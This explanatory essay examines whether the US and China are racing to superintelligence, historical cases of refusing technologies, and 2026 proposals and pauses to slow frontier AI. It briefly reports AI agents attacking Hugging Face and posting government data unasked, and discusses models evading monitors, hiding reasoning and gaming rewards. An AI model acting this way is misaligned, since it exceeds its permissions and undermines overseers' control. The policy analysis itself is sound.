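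Winning doesn't always mean reaching superintelligence first, though. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) found that the proposal had not yet significantly influenced American policy. For David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling chips to China can count as progress, but someone who fears Chinese superintelligence would want to stop the sales. The US government has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

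China's government has said since 2017 that it wants to be a world leader in AI by 2030, but its plans are mostly about using AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AI 52 times and gives computing power its own chapter. The aim is to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. China's aging population and weak demand at home give its leaders pressing reasons to want robots and more productive factories, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

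Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy. The Five-Year Plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, reported no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project and said that most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent. They concluded that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using the specter of Chinese AGI to justify it.

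These sources overlap. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on his work. Transformer's main funder is a foundation worried about catastrophic risk. But RAND separately found that discussion in Beijing was less abstract than in Washington and centered on economic uses.

China's public plans show that it isn't using AGI to rally the country the way the United States used the Moon landing. But published plans are weak evidence about secret projects. American budget documents in 1943, for example, didn't mention the atomic bomb.

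By the fall of 2026 the evidence had become more mixed. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to *China also thinks AI could kill us*, a Wall Street Journal story in Mint. Earlier that year, when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that can find security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August one of them, Z.AI, said it had. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, had told employees in July that the company would work for two years on AI that can improve itself and spend billions of dollars on safety. At least one Chinese company now seems to be, in *The Wire China*'s terms, racing to AGI as well.

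A Chinese company's ambitions aren't the same as the government's, and the government also seems to be taking the dangers more seriously. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatens human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article didn't call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they may be trying to catch up with American companies without having thought much about where those companies are going.

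### About half a year behind

VandeHei reports that most of the experts Axios talks to think Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year, but there is no reliable way to measure the gap and every new release changes the estimates. Chinese researchers told the Journal that they were behind by months or more. RAND expected American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to hold China back, but still expected it to remain at least a close second.

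Such a small gap could mean that the race is close, or that Chinese companies are good at following, since copying is easier than inventing. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models, many of them Chinese, repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months. If followers progress by copying the leader, their speed depends partly on the leader's.

Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind American developers and keeps pace by copying them, but would progress only a third as fast alone. (These numbers are invented.) If the Americans paused for a year, the company would catch up in the first six months and move ahead by only two months' worth of progress in the next six. A second company that could progress just as fast without copying would end the year six months ahead. Before the pause, the two companies would have looked the same, because both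 were six months behind and keeping pace. Amodei's claim that authoritarian states would carry on if the democracies stopped therefore depends on how well China can innovate without an American lead, which the size of the gap doesn't measure.

A short lag also limits what the winner gains. An article on the Lowy Institute's site argues that if American companies achieve superintelligence, Chinese ones will probably follow closely, so the United States will have no monopoly unless its advantage is decisive at once. Even a month's lead could be decisive if AI then improves itself very quickly, but half a year may not matter much if factories, laboratories and armies take years to put it to use. With such slow adoption, the countries would still compete, but neither would win outright by being first, and the one that came second would lose far less than the word "race" implies.

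### How belief in a race can create one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race toward decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could come true. Each government watches what the other does, often can't tell defensive moves from offensive ones, and prepares for the worst. Those preparations give the other side stronger evidence of a race.

Something similar has already happened with AI. China's 2017 AI plan alarmed American officials and defense companies. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly because it feared that China would reach AGI first. Xi responded by pushing for a self-sufficient AI industry, including Chinese-made chips, which Americans can read as proof that China is racing. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group describes a snowball effect in which tighter American controls lead a cornered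 China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

How far such a cycle goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose one country raises its spending by $10 billion, and each country then responds to the other's latest increase with an increase half as large. The increases of $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on add up to $20 billion. If each increase is 90 percent of the last, the total is $100 billion. If each fully matches the last, spending never levels off. A false alarm can therefore fade away or start a real race, depending on how nervous the two countries already are.

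Race talk can also weaken the people who might stop a race. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 complained that the American AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The plan's opening line describes a race for global dominance. In the United States, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. When advocates of caution lose influence in one country, the other has less reason to expect restraint from it.

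Some people gain from the race narrative even if it is false. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts, Altman warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Chinese institutions have an interest in rejecting the narrative, because a country that is behind would benefit if the leader slowed down. A text on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, calls the narrative misleading and harmful, and it may be right.

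The claim that the race is a fiction can go too far, because the United States and China would be rivals even without Silicon Valley. AI is useful to armies, and neither government wants to depend on the other's technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that some competition is inevitable for now, but they dispute that China is sprinting toward AGI. If China only wants good AI for its factories and armed forces, it has less to lose from a limit on superintelligence.

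### Telling a real race from an imagined one

Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, the location and use of chips, and government spending. Flerov successfully used the first sign in 1942. The table applies these signs and a few others to China.

| Evidence | What a national sprint to superintelligence would look like | China by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official goals | A target for AGI, though a government could hide it | Detailed goals for adoption; a cautious mention of general AI |
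| Computing power | The state gathers chips for a few enormous training projects | A national network to share computing; no concerted move to centralize it |
| Openness | Top researchers fall silent and the best models stay secret | Companies still publish strong open models |
| Companies' aims | Several companies work on self-improving AI with state backing | Z.AI has a two-year project; others discuss the idea |
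| Response to a rival's pause | Keeps going at about the same speed | Unknown |

Spending is harder to interpret. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US output, a share that would be about $75 billion a year for China. RAND reports a state-backed fund of $8.2 billion for AI startups and tens of billions in private investment from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Bank of China has announced another 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years. The total may not be far below $75 billion a year, but it covers everything from chips to factory robots, whereas the Manhattan Project spent its money on one weapon.

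Several of these signs could change quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States over security concerns. This might be an early step toward secrecy or an ordinary precaution against spying. If the best Chinese companies stopped releasing their models and the government took over their chips, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's 2025 conclusion would no longer be reliable.

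On present evidence, China's government is trying hard to catch up in AI and spread it through the economy, but it probably isn't racing to build superintelligence. This is only partly reassuring, because a country determined to match every American advance could reach superintelligence soon after the United States without having set out to build it.

The race between American companies is much easier to verify. A sprint in the United States at 0.4 percent of output would cost roughly $120 billion a year, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centers. Their leaders say openly that they are trying to build AGI, and the companies hurry when a rival seems close. Unlike a race with China, this one is between companies that answer to a single government.

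## Can a valuable technology be refused or slowed?

The leading American AI companies are all subject to the US government, which could order them to slow down or stop. People who call AI inevitable doubt that any government would give up something so valuable, or could enforce the decision if it did. But governments and scientists have turned down valuable technologies before, and in 2026 some AI companies chose to slow parts of their own work.

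Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists many valuable technologies that people have refused or slowed. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although strep A kills about half a million people a year. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar case in a 2025 *Guardian* article. He was answering people such as Silicon Valley's "effective accelerationists", who wrote in a manifesto that the engine of technology and capital "cannot be stopped". Lovely replied that technology results from deliberate human choices, and that people have changed the forces behind those choices before.

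Such lists show that restraint is possible, but not how common it is, because the people who compiled them were looking for examples. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people ordinarily underestimate how common restraint is, since a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. It is also often hard to tell whether people refused a technology or gave up on it because it didn't work well. The details of particular cases are therefore more useful than a count.

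### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Cloning people would have appealed mainly to infertile couples who wanted a genetically related child, and to parents who had lost one. That March President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off too. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo in a woman, with a sentence of up to ten years, and dozens of other countries passed bans. The United States still has no federal law against human cloning, and a 2005 United Nations declaration on it is not binding.

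Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. (A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence.) The restraint therefore looks complete so far, despite the gaps in the law. But it required little sacrifice. The team that cloned Dolly got one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method. They had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two surviving babies. A doctor who tried this with people could expect many miscarriages and perhaps some children with severe health problems, and most infertile couples had other treatments.

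Editing an embryo's genes is more tempting, and in 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A ban on such editing can survive a breach because one breach does limited harm and punishment discourages the next person. Punishing the first offender would not be enough if a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.

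### Biological weapons

Biological weapons seemed capable of mass killing at a fraction of the cost of nuclear weapons. American tests over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that one aircraft could spread a lethal agent over a very large area, so the military had reason to think the weapons would work. Nixon gave up relatively little when he renounced them in 1969, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little sense in developing a cheap alternative that poorer enemies could copy.

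The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons. It had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's official sponsors, but soon after signing, it set up a network of nominally civilian laboratories to expand its weapons program. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments grasped the size of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the leak in 1992.

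As far as anyone knows, the United States has gone without biological weapons for more than half a century, while the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for most of the years before its collapse. The treaty still helped make these weapons disgraceful, and no state is known to have used them on a large scale since Japan did in China during the Second World War. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect its own biodefense work and its companies' secrets.

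### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test of whether people will give up money to refuse a technology. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Protesters and lawyers delayed plants, regulators added requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and utilities canceled more than 100 orders, some for plants they had already begun to build. Austria finished a reactor and then voted by 50.5 percent to 49.5 percent not to switch it on. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after Chernobyl, and Germany closed its last in 2023.

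Fear only partly explains why the United States slowed its building of nuclear reactors. Utilities were canceling orders before the Three Mile Island accident because interest rates had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and they could burn coal or gas instead. France came to get about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, and China is still building them. The restraint was therefore partial and limited to some countries, and it is now weakening. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, largely to run data centers.

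### Geoengineering trials

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that it would cost a little over $2 billion a year for the first 15 years, which is tiny compared with the damage from climate change. Critics fear that it would disrupt rainfall and give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

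Opponents have stopped even very small solar geoengineering experiments. In 2012, British researchers dropped a plan to spray water from a balloon after a dispute that included a patent application by people close to the project. Harvard researchers planned a first flight in Sweden in 2021 that would only test equipment, and eventually wanted to release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust. No Swedish law forbade the project, but the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected, and the project's own advisory committee recommended against the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

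This restraint delayed the research by more than a decade, but it is fragile. In 2022 the startup Make Sunsets released sulfur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without seeking permission, and the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments. By 2025 a British government agency was funding outdoor trials, and a private company, Stardust, had raised $60 million for its own version of the technology.

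| Technology | Expected gain | Who held back, and how | How complete and lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Children for a small number of people | Governments and scientists, through bans and professional disapproval | No proven case in nearly 30 years |
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | The United States alone, then most countries by treaty | Lasting in the United States; the Soviet Union cheated for about two decades |
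| Nuclear power | Large supplies of electricity | Voters, regulators and utilities, country by country | Partial, and now reversing in some places |
| Geoengineering trials | Much cheaper cooling of the planet | Researchers and funders, under public pressure | Stopped several trials; weakening since 2022 |

### Were the rewards too small?

Some of these technologies may have been as valuable as AI. Rick Korzekwa, who summarized AI Impacts' case studies of resisted technologies in 2023, put the value at stake in nuclear power, geoengineering and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, which is comparable to some estimates for AI. But he added that it was unclear who could have captured that value. A company that cooled the planet would have had trouble charging the people who benefited, whereas AI companies already charge their customers.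 AI may therefore offer its developers more than these technologies offered anyone.

Nuclear power comes closest to AI in the private rewards it offered, but a utility that gave up on a reactor could sell the same electricity from a coal plant. A company that gives up on AGI has no other product that does most intellectual work. The objection is therefore largely right about how large AI's rewards are and how far they go to private owners. It is weaker as a claim that restraint can't work, because governments partly decide how much of those rewards companies may keep. A licensing rule, or liability for the damage a model does, would make a dangerous model worth less to its owner.

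Holding back while others go ahead may also be riskier with AI than with nuclear power or cloning. Austrians who voted against their reactor lost little when France went on building, and a couple who decided against cloning lost nothing if another couple went ahead. But a country that gives up a decisive weapon may lose a great deal if its enemy keeps one. Biological weapons resemble AI most in this respect, and in their case a major power cheated on a huge scale. Still, all four technologies arrived more slowly, or in fewer places, than their supporters wanted, which suggests that slowing AI is a more realistic aim than refusing it permanently.

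### Amodei's case for slowing down

In January 2026 Dario Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons for the change.

Amodei thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If that recursive self-improvement continued unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. His other reason was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on unrelated targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents did little damage, but some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet by hijacking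 computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

He also explained why he had seen little point in the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. He thought models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reason to want extra time in 2026, but researchers might also have used a pause of a few years after 2023 to build the testing and security that companies were hurrying to add.

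His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to do. Some banks already host supervisors in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

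Amodei's two new reasons concern whether slowing down would be good. In January he had objected that it was impossible, because rivals would carry on and nobody could make them stop. Although a frightening incident doesn't make Chinese data centers easier to inspect, it can make rivals more willing to cooperate, and the first responses from American companies suggested that it had.

When Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, other AI leaders supported him, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. Demis Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details to settle. In July, 1,134 people at AI laboratories had already signed a letter asking the government to develop the means to pace AI, according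 to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

They had agreed to little. Altman said progress would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be", as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported. Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown altogether. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman also thought companies could start slowing down without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. If he is right, they have little excuse to wait for legal changes. But a voluntary arrangement would not cover Meta or any other company that didn't want to join.

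### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea the day after the essay appeared. He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen, though he said guardrails were possible. Later that month, after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

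On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies mostly on companies regulating themselves. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. That is better than nothing, since breaking a public promise embarrasses a company. But Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause only seven months earlier.

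Chinese state media treated the essay as an attack. The *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). *China Daily* compared the American companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and China's Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering. These papers speak for a government with an interest in discrediting chip controls, but Amodei made their criticism easier by asking for both a slower pace and tighter restrictions on Chinese developers. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he wanted China to slow down more than the United States.

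The official Chinese response was less hostile than the editorials. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* notes that on September 14, the day of the *China Daily* editorial, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that also warned of "recursive self-improvement". The editorial itself recommended cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone. So both governments may fear recursive self-improvement, and talks about limiting it could start from that shared fear.

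### What the companies did

OpenAI had already stopped some training before Amodei's essay. It halted development in July after the Hugging Face attack became public, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was moving resources to safety. The pause on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, lasted a little over two weeks. In mid-September, the company's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

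In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, just after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. In one case the agents found public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would resume only when confident that it had more safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

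On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

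Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and can't check when pretraining starts. But in its October prospectus, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk, so the delay is probably real. It didn't stop Anthropic from selling new models, two of which had come out earlier that month.

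Google kept releasing models even though Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan in September. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis called Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "the new #1". A release doesn't show how fast Google was training its next model, but it did give customers and investors an alternative while OpenAI waited. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

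These pauses are evidence against the strongest claims of inevitability, because executives stopped training runs worth a great deal of money. But delaying a company's training doesn't necessarily delay AI progress by the same amount. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's researchers could keep running experiments and improving older models during the delay.

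Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Though shorter than six weeks, this wait could matter more, because each model helps to build the next and the waits add up. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress, Lifland expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wanted a law requiring everybody to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated, with wide uncertainty, that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He was modeling a process that nobody has seen, so his figures are best used to compare the measures.

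Even the longest of these delays is not evidence that people could refuse AI, because the companies stopped only briefly, for reasons they chose, and intended to start again. A refusal would have to hold against people who badly wanted to continue.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that could last longer. Developers would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. A week later Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They also called on other developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on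 superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman had once said that technology happens because it is possible, but he now treated superintelligence as something people could choose not to build.

Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is another way of writing the loss from the scaling laws:

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely words at each step. Lower values mean better predictions, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain value. Pachocki didn't say what the first value should be.

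Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, answered for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures. He objected mainly that loss describes a model after pretraining, before developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, write code and act as an agent. Figures for OpenAI's past models, given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show how much this leaves out. The capability index used in these figures combines results from many tests.

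| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also worried that developers would game the measure or rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He preferred to combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside evaluators, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

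These are strong objections to using loss alone, but OpenAI had proposed it alongside other measurements. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that models anyone can download improved about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best such models did overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that the same would hold, because companies under a limit would put more effort into everything else. Halving the speed would still make a year's progress take two years, a much longer delay than Anthropic's six weeks.

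Kaplan conceded, in OpenAI's favor, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. A limit on pretraining might therefore keep models easier to monitor even if it didn't stop them from becoming more capable. But Anthropic's larger models had scored as slightly better aligned than its smaller ones, although larger models are also better at noticing that they are being tested.

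A shared limit does little if each company checks its own compliance. OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits, and the company's published figures come from internal code that outsiders can't use to check them, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

### A longer pause, and who would check it

Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely. Only the worry about authoritarian states depends on whether others would keep building AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether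 he would support an indefinite pause that included everybody. If he wouldn't, inevitability isn't his real reason for building.

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would also show China that the United States was serious. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

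Amodei and Lifland agree on more than the labels "build" and "pause" suggest. Both would keep building if China could not be held to a deal, and Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposed legislation. They disagree about how much time safety work needs, and about whether a deal that would provide that much time is realistic enough to put first. Amodei lists global coordination last and stresses how hard compliance would be to verify. The AI Futures Project originally put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, though its *How to pace the US frontier* allows that starting domestically may be better in practice.

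Slowing American development first may be less risky than Amodei's argument about authoritarian states implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, now six or seven months behind, would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American ones so closely, so an American slowdown would slow them somewhat too. On that estimate, the United States could risk a modest slowdown without China's agreement, but not one lasting the many years that Lifland thinks necessary, which is why his plan needs a treaty and Amodei's mostly doesn't.

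A treaty would have to make cheating a bad bet. A government that cares only about its own advantage will keep to a limit if

gain from cheating < chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose cheating on a treaty would be worth $100 billion. To deter this, the penalty has to be over $1 trillion if inspectors would catch it one time in ten, but only about $111 billion if they would catch it nine times in ten. Verification raises the chance of being caught, and enforcement supplies the penalty. The Biological Weapons Convention had almost no verification or enforcement. If a government thinks superintelligence would let it dominate everyone, the gain could be so large that no believable penalty would deter it, unless it also feared losing control of the superintelligence.

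AI should be easier to inspect than germs, because training a frontier model takes large data centers full of specialized chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other.

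*AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Iran could keep part of its nuclear industry, but if it broke the rules, other countries would have time to notice and respond. An AI agreement could likewise limit chips so that anyone who broke it would need a long time to train a dangerous model.

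Suppose such a model takes 10²⁷ operations, and a government hides 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training would take

10²⁷ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years

which is plenty of warning. But if researchers found ways to cut the computing needed to a third each year, then after three years the same chips could do the job in three and a half months. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than five times the outside estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model from 2023.

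A long pause would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, as Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a few mathematicians are working on a better training method. Lifland's preferred domestic measure, a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, would help because most new training methods have to be tested in large experiments.

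Even good inspections don't guarantee that a deal will last. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement. The United States withdrew from it anyway in 2018, after a change of president, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.
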